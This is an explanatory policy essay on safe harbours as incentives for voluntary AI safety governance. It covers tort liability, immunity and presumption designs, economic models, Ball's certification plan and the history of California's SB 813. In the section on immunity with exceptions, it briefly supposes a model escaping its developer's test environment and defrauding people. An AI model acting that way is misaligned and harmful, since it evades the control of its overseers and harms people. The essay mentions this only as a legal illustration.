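# Legal protection as an incentive for AI companies to accept voluntary governance

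## What companies and governments exchange

Some governments offer AI companies legal protection in return for safety work that the law does not require. The company joins a voluntary arrangement (a code, certification scheme, agreement or trial programme), and the government limits a specific legal consequence the company would otherwise face. This protection is usually called a safe harbour, and it applies only if the company meets stated conditions. Some safe harbours bar a whole class of lawsuits, while others only make it easier to show compliance, as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does. Most proposals concern frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models.

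The value of the protection depends on the legal risk it removes. An AI company faces two kinds of legal risk. People injured by its systems can sue it for damages, and public authorities can penalise it for breaking a rule.

### Lawsuits by injured people

In one injury claim against an AI company, the parents of a Chinese national with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California state court after their daughter died. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

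Their claim falls under tort law, the mostly judge-made state law that gives people a remedy for wrongful injury. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that negligence is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers today. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions that a reasonably careful person would take in the same situation. California's standard jury instruction adds little to that definition, so twelve laypeople must decide what a careful AI developer would have done.

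According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff must ordinarily prove a duty, a breach of that duty, an injury the law recognises, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. Duty is probably the easiest of these for the parents to prove. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm, whether or not they have a contract with it. To prove breach, the parents might argue that OpenAI released the model without properly testing how it answered questions about prescription drugs.

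Causation is harder to prove. The parents must show that the company's carelessness, and not just the chatbot's advice, led to the death. They could do so by showing that better testing would have led OpenAI to add a safeguard that would have saved their daughter. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter rules, thinks this step will defeat many claims because nobody can trace the inner workings of a model. Ramakrishnan is less worried, pointing out that courts have often relaxed the proof required when the ordinary rule would shut out a whole category of deserving plaintiffs, as they did for people with asbestos-related cancers.

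The plaintiff in a civil case has the burden of proof, which means she must show that her account is more likely true than not. Much of the evidence is inside the company, in test results, internal messages and records of release decisions. She gets it through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery is expensive for both sides. Plaintiffs also need experts to interpret what they find, and Ramakrishnan notes that many qualified experts used to work for the frontier developers, may still hold their shares, or depend on them for access to models.

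Product liability would spare the parents some of this. It makes the commercial seller of a defective product pay for the injuries the defect causes, generally regardless of how careful the seller was (strict liability). But no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and services fall under ordinary negligence.

Strict liability also covers abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil likens frontier AI development to two examples of these, a neighbour's dynamite and a neighbour's pet tiger. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer collects only part of the benefit its model brings to the world, so making it pay for every harm regardless of fault would lead it to hold back useful abilities, such as answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine.

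How much a company pays depends partly on what it knew. Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's losses, including pain and suffering. A jury can add punitive damages if the company was reckless, meaning it went ahead despite a known and serious risk. For example, a developer could owe the family both kinds of damages if it released its model after finding in its own tests that the model gave dangerous tapering schedules.

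Suits like this one are no longer rare. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, agreed to settle five cases over harm to teenagers. In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law filed three more suits against OpenAI. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) lists product liability, negligence and wrongful death among the claims. Each company has defended itself by saying that it took reasonable precautions, and Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behaviour. OpenAI answered the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, by saying that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and that the model had passed. The argument in court is therefore largely about what reasonable care requires of an AI developer, and a company would make some concessions to have that question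 settled in its favour beforehand.

### Penalties from public authorities

A regulator or state attorney general can act against a company even if no one has been injured. It can allege that the company broke a statute or regulation and ask for a fine or an order to change the company's conduct. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and a developer that ignores these requirements risks civil penalties. Authorities can also sue over harm to the public. Florida, for example, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to a report linked from CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

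Protection against one kind of legal claim may leave a company exposed to another, even when both can arise from the same event. For example, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), an early and influential proposal, would shield certified developers from tort suits over what users do with their models, but would leave them subject to civil rights and consumer protection law.

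### Why following the rules does not settle a case

Under American common law, a company can lose a negligence suit even if it followed the applicable rules or did what its competitors do. Compliance is evidence of care, but a jury can still find that the company should have done more.

The classic decision on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off the New Jersey coast. Four other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater after the morning's weather report. The two tugs missed the radio forecasts, including an evening one that predicted worse weather, because the only receivers on board belonged to the masters and did not work. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios at the time. Judge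 Learned Hand still held the tugs liable. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", and that courts must decide what care requires.

Hand's famous passage went further than the case needed. He found that some operators had radios and some did not, so there was no custom of sailing without them, and he concluded that the operators who had them were right and the others "too slack". This narrower reasoning may matter more for AI companies, because a plaintiff can use one developer's voluntary precaution as evidence against a rival that did not take it.

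Courts treat statutes similarly, but in a way that favours plaintiffs. The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) is a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often follow it. Under section 14, a person who breaks a safety statute without excuse is negligent if the statute aims to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. Under section 16, obeying a statute is evidence of care, but a jury can still find a person negligent for failing to take further precautions, unless the statute forbids them. The rule goes back to a railway case that the US Supreme Court decided in the late nineteenth century. Florida's Third District Court of Appeal restated it in *Nicosia v. Otis Elevator Co* (1989), a suit against the lift manufacturer, holding that compliance with a statute is evidence of due care but "not conclusive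 on the issue".

The Restatement's commentary treats standards from private organisations and recommendations from government agencies as a kind of custom, so voluntary codes have no better standing than other industry customs. If OpenAI had followed a respected testing standard for medical questions, its lawyers could tell the jury so, but the parents' lawyers could reply that the standard was too low.

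Courts do sometimes let compliance decide a case. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, argues that judges defer to a legislature or regulator that has already made the policy choice a claim depends on, even when no statute requires them to. On his account, a jury can still demand more than a rule that sets only a minimum, but compliance with a rule that fully resolves the safety question can defeat the claim. This currently helps AI developers little, because few public rules that courts could defer to specify how safe a frontier model has to be.

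With a statutory safe harbour, the legislature decides in advance how much a given kind of compliance will count, so the company no longer has to wait for a jury's verdict to find out.

### Why governments offer protection

Companies face no penalty for staying out of a voluntary arrangement. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced safety commitments from seven AI companies, and eight more signed in September. Their promises included testing their models for misuse and for national security risks, including the risk of making weapons easier to develop. Companies faced no legal sanction for refusing to sign and received no legal benefit for signing. Signing may even have added some risk, since a plaintiff could cite a broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

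Governments could instead make safety measures compulsory, but they have often tried and failed. In 2024, California's legislature passed a frontier AI safety bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed reporting duties on developers of the largest models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The California and New York laws show that legislation is possible, but they mainly require disclosure and leave developers wide discretion over which precautions to take. A policymaker who wants more than that but lacks the votes to require it can try offering companies something in return. Ball describes governance as working through fines and damages on one side and benefits, such as legal protection and easier market access, on the other. He also accepts that an opt-in system has to compete with the status quo, and that a company that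 sees little danger in ordinary law has little reason to join.

Another argument for legal protection, which would hold even if mandates were easy to pass, is that the threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from looking for danger. A developer that tests its model and records the results can use those records to show a jury that it was diligent, but a plaintiff can also use them as evidence against it. If the developer knew of a risk and released the model anyway, it may face punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially troubling for frontier AI because the companies themselves hold so much of the knowledge about its risks. Makers of chemicals and cars have the same incentive to avoid finding out, but they also have regulators who can demand tests or investigate. He bases his case on legal reasoning and the history of litigation over toxic substances, and does not measure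 how much testing AI companies have avoided.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider raising the damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, or that decline to hire independent investigators. He thinks the law must ultimately require this work, and he does not conclude that protection from lawsuits would fix the problem. The same diagnosis therefore supports threatening developers with higher damages at least as well as it supports rewarding them with legal protection.

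Much of the burden of these rewards falls on people who took no part in the bargain. A government that limits lawsuits gives up claims that belong to whoever gets hurt, such as the parents in California, whereas one that waives its own fines gives up only its own power to punish.

### Other rules called safe harbours

The term "safe harbour" is also used in two debates where no such bargain exists. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US statute, protects online services from liability as the publisher of what other people post. People often call it a safe harbour, and its protection is very broad, but a website can qualify without making any safety commitment, such as passing an audit or publishing a safety plan. It is also uncertain how far the statute helps AI developers, because it covers information that someone else provided, and a chatbot composes its own answers.

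The other debate concerns outside researchers who test AI models for flaws. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, and other researchers feared lawsuits. Informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues indicated that some researchers had delayed work, picked milder problems or shared results only with close contacts. These discussions are thin evidence of how common the problem was, though they involved people who do this work.

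One proposal asks AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws. To keep ordinary misusers from claiming the same protection, a company could let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or it could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. These promises protect researchers and would not reduce the company's own liability to anyone its model injured.

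## How each protection changes a case and a company's decision to join

A legislature can bar lawsuits against an AI company altogether, or it can only let the company tell a jury that it followed the rules. Several kinds of protection fall between these, and a hypothetical lawsuit shows how they differ. A criminal uses a developer's AI model to write malware that shuts down a hospital chain. The hospitals and injured patients sue the developer for $2 billion, arguing that a careful company would have blocked requests for such code. The developer had joined a voluntary arrangement and followed its rules.

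Without protection, the plaintiffs must prove negligence. The developer can first ask the judge to dismiss the case by arguing that the complaint, even if true, describes no valid claim. If the judge refuses, discovery begins. Ball notes that nearly all tort cases end in dismissal or settlement. A protection therefore matters mostly for its effect on the settlement, and a developer that can get the case dismissed before discovery has little reason to settle.

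### The hospital lawsuit under six protections

Full immunity is the strongest protection. The developer only has to show that it belonged to the arrangement and that the law bars this type of suit. The judge then dismisses the case before discovery, so the plaintiffs never find out whether the company was careless. The hospitals and patients bear the whole $2 billion loss unless they have insurance or the criminal can pay. The plaintiffs could still dispute whether the developer met the arrangement's conditions, and a judge might allow discovery on that question alone.

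Immunity with exceptions works the same way, but the legislature leaves some conduct open to suit. Ball's proposal, for example, would shield AI companies from suits over user misuse. His analogy is that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. The shield would cover the hospital attack, because a user carried it out, but not a case where a model escaped from its developer's test environment and began defrauding people by itself.

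A legislature could also make an exception for recklessness. Before discovery, plaintiffs would then have to describe specific facts suggesting that the developer knew of the danger and ignored it. The company would still hold most of that evidence, so the exception may help few people unless a whistleblower or a published report supplies it.

A damages cap limits what the plaintiffs can collect. They must still prove negligence, and the developer must still go through discovery. If the plaintiffs win their full $2 billion claim and the cap is $500 million, they bear the remaining $1.5 billion. The same cap wouldn't reduce the developer's liability in a $100 million case over an attack on a single hospital.

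An affirmative defence requires the developer to prove that it followed the arrangement's rules. If it succeeds, it pays nothing and the plaintiffs bear the whole loss, even if they could have shown that a careful company would have done more. The plaintiffs are entitled to examine the audit reports, test logs and testimony offered as proof, so the case usually goes through at least some discovery. A judge can still end it before trial if the records leave no real dispute.

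A rebuttable presumption makes the court assume that the developer took reasonable care until the plaintiffs disprove it. This may help the developer less than it seems to, because plaintiffs in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness. Under the ordinary federal rule of evidence, a presumption only requires the other side to produce some evidence against it, and does not change who must persuade the jury. The developer gains more if the statute requires stronger evidence to rebut the presumption, such as clear and convincing evidence. Either way, the plaintiffs will normally get discovery because they need it to rebut the presumption, but they bear the loss if they fail.

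A statute could also treat compliance as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care. Common law already does this, so the statute would give companies little added reason to join. Plaintiffs would have the same burden of proof and the same access to documents, and they would still recover in full if they won.

This order is approximate. A $10 million cap, for example, would be worth more to the developer than an affirmative defence it would struggle to prove.

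### Protection from fines

Reduced fines and enforcement forbearance concern public authorities, so they do not affect the hospitals' lawsuit. If a statute reduces fines for members of an arrangement, the authority must still prove a violation, but the developer pays a smaller penalty if it succeeds. With forbearance, the regulator promises to seek a lower penalty or none as long as the developer keeps to the conditions. Forbearance can save a company more money than a reduced fine, but it is less secure. A new agency head may be able to withdraw the promise, and it generally does not bind other authorities.

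### When joining pays

A company that cares only about money joins an arrangement when the protection reduces its expected liability by more than the cost of joining. Expected liability is the average yearly cost of lawsuits. It equals the chance of an accident, times the chance that a court holds the company liable, times the damages.

Say the hospital attack has a 1% chance of happening in any year and the developer has a 30% chance of losing the resulting $2 billion lawsuit. Its expected liability is then:

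1% × 30% × $2 billion = $6 million a year

Joining costs $5 million a year in audits, staff time and delayed releases. Immunity removes the full $6 million of expected liability, so the developer joins and comes out $1 million ahead. A presumption that cuts the chance of liability from 30% to 20% removes only $2 million, so the developer stays out.

The value of a protection depends as much on the developer's chance of losing without it as on the protection's strength. If that chance is only 10%, the developer's expected liability is $2 million, and even immunity is not worth $5 million to it. Many AI cases could be like this if causation proves as hard to establish as Gabriel Weil expects. A government could then offer immunity and still attract no developers.

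A company with few assets also has less to gain from legal protection. If the developer owned only $500 million, a lawsuit could take no more than that, and its expected liability would be $1.5 million. Bankruptcy would in effect cap its damages whether or not it joined. The economist Shavell (2005) calls such parties "judgment-proof" and explains that they engage in dangerous activities too readily because they will never pay for all the harm they might cause.

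The example leaves out legal fees, which make protections that end a case early more valuable. If defending the hospital lawsuit cost $100 million, immunity would save the developer roughly another $1 million a year. A presumption would save little of that, since the developer would still have to go through discovery.

### What protection does to precautions

The developer can make its model safer by running a better misuse filter, which costs $2.5 million a year and halves the chance of an attack to 0.5%. This cuts expected harm from $20 million a year to $10 million, a reduction worth four times the filter's cost. The developer, however, compares that cost with its own expected liability.

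| Protection | Expected liability without filter | Expected liability with filter | Developer's saving | Buys the filter for $2.5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (30% chance of liability) | $6 million | $3 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Presumption (20%) | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million | No |
| Immunity (0%) | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

The filter pays for itself only if the chance of liability is above 25%. If a presumption reduced the chance from 30% to 26%, the company would still have a financial reason to use the filter, but a reduction to 24% would remove that reason.

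With these numbers, 25% is also the threshold above which immunity is worth $5 million to the developer. Immunity therefore attracts the developer only when the threat of lawsuits would have made it buy the filter anyway. The exact match is a coincidence, but a company with more to fear from lawsuits will generally pay more for protection and would have taken more care without it.

The arrangement could require the filter, but this would make joining more expensive. Outside the arrangement, the developer would buy the filter and carry $3 million of expected liability, for a total of $5.5 million a year. If it had to pay $2.5 million for the filter on top of the $5 million joining cost, membership would cost $7.5 million and it would stay out. For the developer to join with the filter required, the government would have to bring the other costs of joining below $3 million.

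Even then, the hospitals and patients would be worse off than without the arrangement. If the developer uses the filter and has no protection, harm averages $10 million a year, of which the developer pays $3 million and the hospitals and patients bear $7 million. If the developer has immunity and must use the filter, they bear all $10 million. If it has immunity and no such requirement, they bear $20 million.

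### Reputation, customers and the threat of a law

These calculations make three assumptions that are not very realistic: that an accident does not hurt the company's reputation, that joining does not itself change the risk, and that the law will stay the same whether or not the company joins.

An attack on hospitals would probably cost the developer customers even if it were immune from liability. If each attack cost it $500 million in lost business, halving the risk would save $2.5 million a year, enough for an immune developer to break even on the filter. The presumption leaves some liability in place, so a developer with that protection would break even if each attack cost it $100 million in lost business.

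Whether customers respond this way depends partly on what they know about a product's safety. Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, found that the market gives sellers adequate incentives to invest in safety when buyers can judge it in advance or learn about it from experience. If buyers underestimate the danger, sellers invest too little unless they expect to pay for all the harm. Customers also have less reason to care when the harm falls on other people, as with pollution. The hospital's patients, for example, would bear the harm but did not choose the model.

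Segerson also gives a fuller condition for joining. A company adopts a safety measure voluntarily if:

B<sub>v</sub> + S − C<sub>v</sub> − qL ≥ r(B<sub>m</sub> − C<sub>m</sub> − qL) + (1 − r)(B<sub>o</sub> − pL)

The left side is the company's payoff from volunteering. It earns B<sub>v</sub> from sales and goodwill, receives any subsidy S, pays C<sub>v</sub> for the measure, and loses L if an accident happens anyway, with probability q. L includes damages and lost sales. The right side is its payoff from waiting. With probability r, the government makes the measure compulsory, and the company gets benefit B<sub>m</sub> at cost C<sub>m</sub>. Otherwise it does nothing, earns B<sub>o</sub>, and faces a higher accident probability p.

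Here joining does change the risk. Suppose the voluntary arrangement includes the filter in its $5 million price and offers the presumption. A member would pay that price and still face $2 million in liability, for a total of $7 million a year. The developer could get the same filter on its own for a total of $5.5 million, so it would need at least $1.5 million in goodwill or subsidy to join. Companies have less reason to join an arrangement for a precaution they can take on their own.

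The threat of a law can supply much of the incentive instead. Segerson shows that if compulsory rules are certain (r = 1), the company always volunteers, even without a subsidy. It will have to take the measure anyway, and volunteering costs no more and may earn some goodwill. Liability doesn't affect the decision because it is the same either way. In the simpler example without the filter, the presumption fell $3 million short of the cost of joining. A 60% chance of a compulsory rule costing $6 million a year would make up the difference, provided that joining exempted the developer from the rule.

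A weak threat of legislation tends to produce a weak voluntary agreement. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator bargaining with a polluter that may face legislation if the talks fail. With one company, some agreement always benefits both sides, but how much the company cleans up depends on how likely legislation is. If it is likely enough, the agreement can reach the ideal level of clean-up, but does not always do so. This is discouraging for AI policy in places where mandates have repeatedly failed, because governments there most need voluntary agreements but have little leverage to negotiate strong ones.

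When an agreement involves several companies, each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent legislation, and Segerson and Miceli found that this makes an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies still had reason to take part when the whole industry faced an emissions tax for missing a shared target. Legal protection has an advantage here because a government can limit it to companies that join, whereas every company benefits when a bill is defeated.

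Rivalry could also give companies a reason to join. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a race between two AI teams in which precautions cost money and time. If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast and carries a disaster risk between about 33% and 78%, both teams would be better off being careful, but competition pushes them to be careless. Letting teams promise each other to be careful, and penalising only those that break a promise, improved safety in that range without punishing teams for taking risks that were worth taking. A team joins because some rivals will be careful only if it promises the same, so no legal protection is necessary. But a disaster in this model destroys only the careless team's own winnings, and there are no hospitals or patients to compensate.

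### Why economists tend to combine rules with liability

A safe harbour replaces some of the pressure from lawsuits with a set of rules. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and rules. Companies often know more than regulators about the risks they create, which favours liability. They may be unable to pay for the harm or may escape being sued, which favours rules. Administrative costs tend to favour liability, because courts get involved only after someone is hurt, whereas regulators have to check companies all the time. These considerations conflict for frontier AI. Developers know their models best, but the damage from a catastrophe could exceed their assets, and victims may be unable to trace the harm to a particular model.

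A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works this out mathematically. Society wants each company to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

Here x is spending on care, p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident and h is the harm. The company instead minimises its own costs:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

In this formula, q is the chance that the company is sued, and y is the value of its assets. If q is below 100%, or the company cannot pay for all the harm, it spends too little on safety. Regulators cannot see how much harm each company might do, so they set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

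The best solution is usually a fairly low compulsory standard combined with liability, which pushes the more dangerous companies to go further. In Shavell's numerical example, potential harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. If companies have $80,000 in assets and face a suit 90% of the time, the law should require them to spend $70 on care. If they have $60,000 and face a suit only half the time, the required spending rises to $86.12, the same as if there were no liability.

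Legal protection has the same effect as a lower chance of being sued. Under this model, a government that grants immunity should therefore require more care than one that leaves lawsuits in place. In the example, the difference is nearly a quarter.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, companies can pay and victims always sue, but companies do not know how much care a court will demand. In their working paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) explain that extra care then both prevents accidents and makes a finding of negligence less likely. If a company is only slightly unsure of the standard, a little extra care greatly improves its chances in court, so it takes more care than is worthwhile. If it is very unsure, extra care hardly changes its chances, and it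 takes too little. Their example of great uncertainty is genetic engineering, then a new technology, and frontier AI is probably similar today.

A compulsory minimum level of care helps with companies that would otherwise take too little. Kolstad and colleagues find that the minimum should generally be below the ideal level, because the fear of lawsuits leads companies to make up the difference. Ewerhart and Schmitz's (1998) comment on the article completed the argument by adding a mild assumption. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a related result for deaths and serious injuries, which money can only partly compensate.

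All of this depends on courts being free to demand more care than the rules require. If compliance is a complete defence, a company has no legal reason to do more than comply, and the legal minimum becomes the level of care it takes. Legislators would then have to get the standard right from the start, which requires information about each developer's risks that they may not have.

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) makes the best case for accepting that difficulty. Courts make mistakes, and the fear of a mistaken verdict discourages companies from entering a market or trying something new. When the public gains more from an activity than the company does, it may be better to find out in advance how risky companies are and set standards accordingly. Compliance should then rule out lawsuits in some situations and only reduce the penalties in others.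 Ketan Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability for AI has the same starting point. The paper's argument is convincing for AI only if someone can assess a developer's risks in advance with reasonable accuracy.

### Capping liability at a posted bond

A company could also put money aside before anything goes wrong. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a system in which the people affected by an AI agent decide whether it may run. The company deploying the agent posts a bond. Supporters and opponents each contribute to a fund, and a formula gives more weight to the number of contributors than to their wealth, so five supporters who pay 4 units each together outweigh one opponent who pays 36. If support is high enough, the company receives a licence for a limited amount of computing power, which the chips enforce.

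While the agent stays within its licence, the company can lose no more than the bond. Outside the licence, its liability has no limit. The company's payoff is:

D(π − ΛH) − Π(1 − E) − the cost of posting the bond

D is 1 if the agent has permission to run and 0 otherwise, and π is the company's profit from running it. The company forfeits its bond, Λ, if an adjudicator has verified harm (H = 1). It faces unlimited liability, Π, only if the agent has left its permitted limits (E = 0).

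A cap of this kind need not weaken the company's incentive to take care, because the company forfeits the bond for verified harm whether or not it was careless. If the hospital developer lost a $600 million bond after every attack, it would pay an average of $6 million a year, the same as if it had a 30% chance of paying $2 billion after each attack. Any bond above $500 million would give it reason to buy the filter.

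A bond this large gives the company little reason to join. With a $500 million bond, the developer would save only $0.5 million a year compared with staying out, and that saving would have to cover every other cost of joining. If tying up the money cost just 1% a year, the bond alone would cost $5 million a year. Chandra and colleagues say the cap makes it rational for companies to join, but their theorems concern how supporters and opponents contribute, not how large the bond can be before companies stay away.

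The bond also protects fewer people than an ordinary lawsuit. It compensates only those who paid into the opponents' fund beforehand and then suffered verified harm, so a patient who had never heard of the agent would get nothing from the bond. Chips can confirm which model ran and how much computing it used, but deciding whether it harmed someone requires an audit or something like a court. Chandra and colleagues limit the scheme to agents whose effects are reversible and limited to a definable community, such as one that allocates electricity on a local grid. They exclude general-purpose consumer chatbots, partly because of the risk of catastrophe.

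## Protection from lawsuits in return for private certification

Several American states have considered bills under which private organisations would assess the safety of AI systems, and some of these bills would have protected the assessed companies from lawsuits. Much of the idea comes from Ball, who published his plan in April 2025 as a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such bills to state legislators. California enacted the best known of them, SB 813, in September 2026, after legislators had removed the legal protection.

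### How Ball's bargain works

Under Ball's plan, a legislature would first set up a government commission to license private standard-setting bodies. Applicants would need technical and legal expertise and proof of independence from the AI industry. A federal commission might include the head of NIST, the government's standards agency, alongside members appointed by the president and Congress. The commission could investigate the private bodies and revoke their licences, but it could not write broad rules, because Ball worries about political interference and a gradual widening of its mission.

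An AI developer could then apply to any of the licensed bodies or to none. The body it chose would audit the developer against published safety and security standards, and repeat the audit every year. While the developer stayed certified, nobody could sue it in tort over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The private body could withdraw this protection if the developer stopped complying. The commission would periodically audit and relicense each private body, and could remove one that had been negligent, for example by ignoring violations.

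The developer would also lose its protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless. The hospitals in the earlier example could therefore recover damages if they proved gross negligence, but not if they proved only ordinary carelessness.

Certified companies could still face other claims, including those over a model that the company was running itself, a visitor's fall in its offices or a breach of a statute. Ball wants the protection to match what the certifiers check. He thinks that if legislators asked certifiers to look for bias in models, certified companies should also get protection from civil rights suits.

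Ball considers full protection the best incentive, but he accepts that a legislature might offer less. It could limit the protection to accidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that limit, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection at all, so the $2 billion hospital case would go ahead. Courts normally work out damages during a lawsuit, but the protection is meant to prevent lawsuits, so Ball suggests that the statute name a neutral party to estimate the damages beforehand.

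A legislature could replace the full protection with a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims, including those that do not involve misuse. Ball expects some companies would then decline to join.

### The case against suing over misuse

Ball's main argument concerns foreseeability. Negligence law generally holds companies responsible only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. Railways can cause only a limited range of accidents, but people use intelligence in everything they do, so it is hard to name a misuse of AI that its developer could not have foreseen. He imagines a world of apes with a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything the drinkers ever did, he argues, nobody would sell the water for long.

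This thought experiment overstates what negligence law requires. A company has to pay only for harm that it failed to take reasonable care to prevent, not for all foreseeable harm. The water seller would owe nothing for most of what the drinkers did, because no reasonable precaution would have stopped them. The same is true of an AI developer whose filters were as good as anyone could fairly expect.

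Ball's comparison of AI developers to phone companies also has a weakness, because many industries with this kind of protection are, as he acknowledges, among the most heavily regulated in America. The comparison therefore supports protecting AI developers only if they follow similarly demanding rules, which under his plan would come from the private certifiers.

His practical objections are stronger. Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. For example, the Chinese startup Monica AI sold an AI agent called Manus that used models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a business had injured someone by using Manus, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, even if it had little to do with the injury. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, can never control misuse as well as a company that keeps its model on its own servers.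 Ball also thinks that if courts compared the two, open-weight developers would in effect be liable however careful they were.

He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise in frontier AI would set its first real safety standards, in whichever cases happened to reach them. One bad ruling could set back American developers in their competition with China. He points to the 1980s, when broader liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and even towns struggling to buy insurance.

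Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of what defendants pay in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays people without an ordinary lawsuit. These figures are a good argument for a compensation fund, but his plan does not include one. Under it, a person injured through ordinary misuse of a certified model would get nothing from the developer.

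### Competition between certifiers

The idea of competing private regulators comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Ball credits their 2023 paper, *Regulatory Markets*, as one of his main inspirations. In the passage he quotes, every company must choose a licensed regulator, but it can compare regulators on cost and efficiency and switch between them. Ball makes choosing a regulator optional, so his plan needs a reward for companies that join.

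He hopes that competition will stop rules from becoming steadily more complicated and expensive. It would also let certifiers try new methods, such as using AI agents to monitor developers continuously. Some certifiers might specialise in open-weight models or in startups that build agents on other companies' models, cases that a single national rulebook might not suit.

Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball would give careful companies a reason to avoid lax certifiers by penalising all of a certifier's clients together. Suppose companies A and B both choose a certifier with a reputation for leniency, and B's poorly supervised model causes a major accident. The commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and A then loses its protection too, even if its own models were safe.

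The strength of this reason depends on how likely revocation is and how long a company would go without protection. In the hospital example, immunity was worth $6 million a year to the developer. Suppose a lenient certifier would save it $1 million a year, and that it would take a year to get certified elsewhere if the lenient one lost its licence. The developer would save money by choosing the lenient certifier unless the chance of revocation was above about 17% a year. That is a high probability, given that Ball wants governments to revoke licences only after serious misconduct. The penalty would deter more if losing a certificate also drove away customers.

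Officials might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence if most of the leading developers used it, because revocation would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once. Ball himself calls collective revocation a blunt instrument.

Certifiers would also have trouble staying independent, because they would have to recruit from a pool of experts with ties to frontier developers. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in those companies, keeping people who recently left the industry off certifiers' boards, or limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. These measures would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but a certifier would still depend on companies that could switch to another certifier.

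### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

SB 813 began on 21 February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*, a bill-tracking page. At first it had nothing to do with AI. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) start with a proposal about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. On 26 March its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced this with a certification scheme for AI that Fathom sponsored. The scheme changed repeatedly over the next 18 months:

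| Version | Who would approve certifiers | What certification or an audit would do in court |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Attorney general | Defeat injury and property damage claims, except over intentional misconduct |
| 1 May 2025 | Attorney general | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| 5 January 2026 | New state commission | No stated effect |
| 16 June 2026 | State agency, using a new commission's criteria | No stated effect |
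| 9 September 2026 (law) | Government Operations Agency | Count as relevant evidence, but not settle the case |

The March 2025 version gave companies much more protection than Ball proposed. It covered all claims for personal injury and property damage, not just those over misuse. It also protected reckless or grossly negligent companies, as long as they had not caused the harm intentionally. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield".

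The bill called this protection an affirmative defence, but a company only had to show that the AI system was certified when the injury happened. It did not have to prove that it had followed the certifier's rules. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 29 April, concluded that the result was "near total immunity".

They gave the example of a company that buys a certified driving system, notices serious safety problems, and puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The bill's only penalty was that the certifier could lose its official status.

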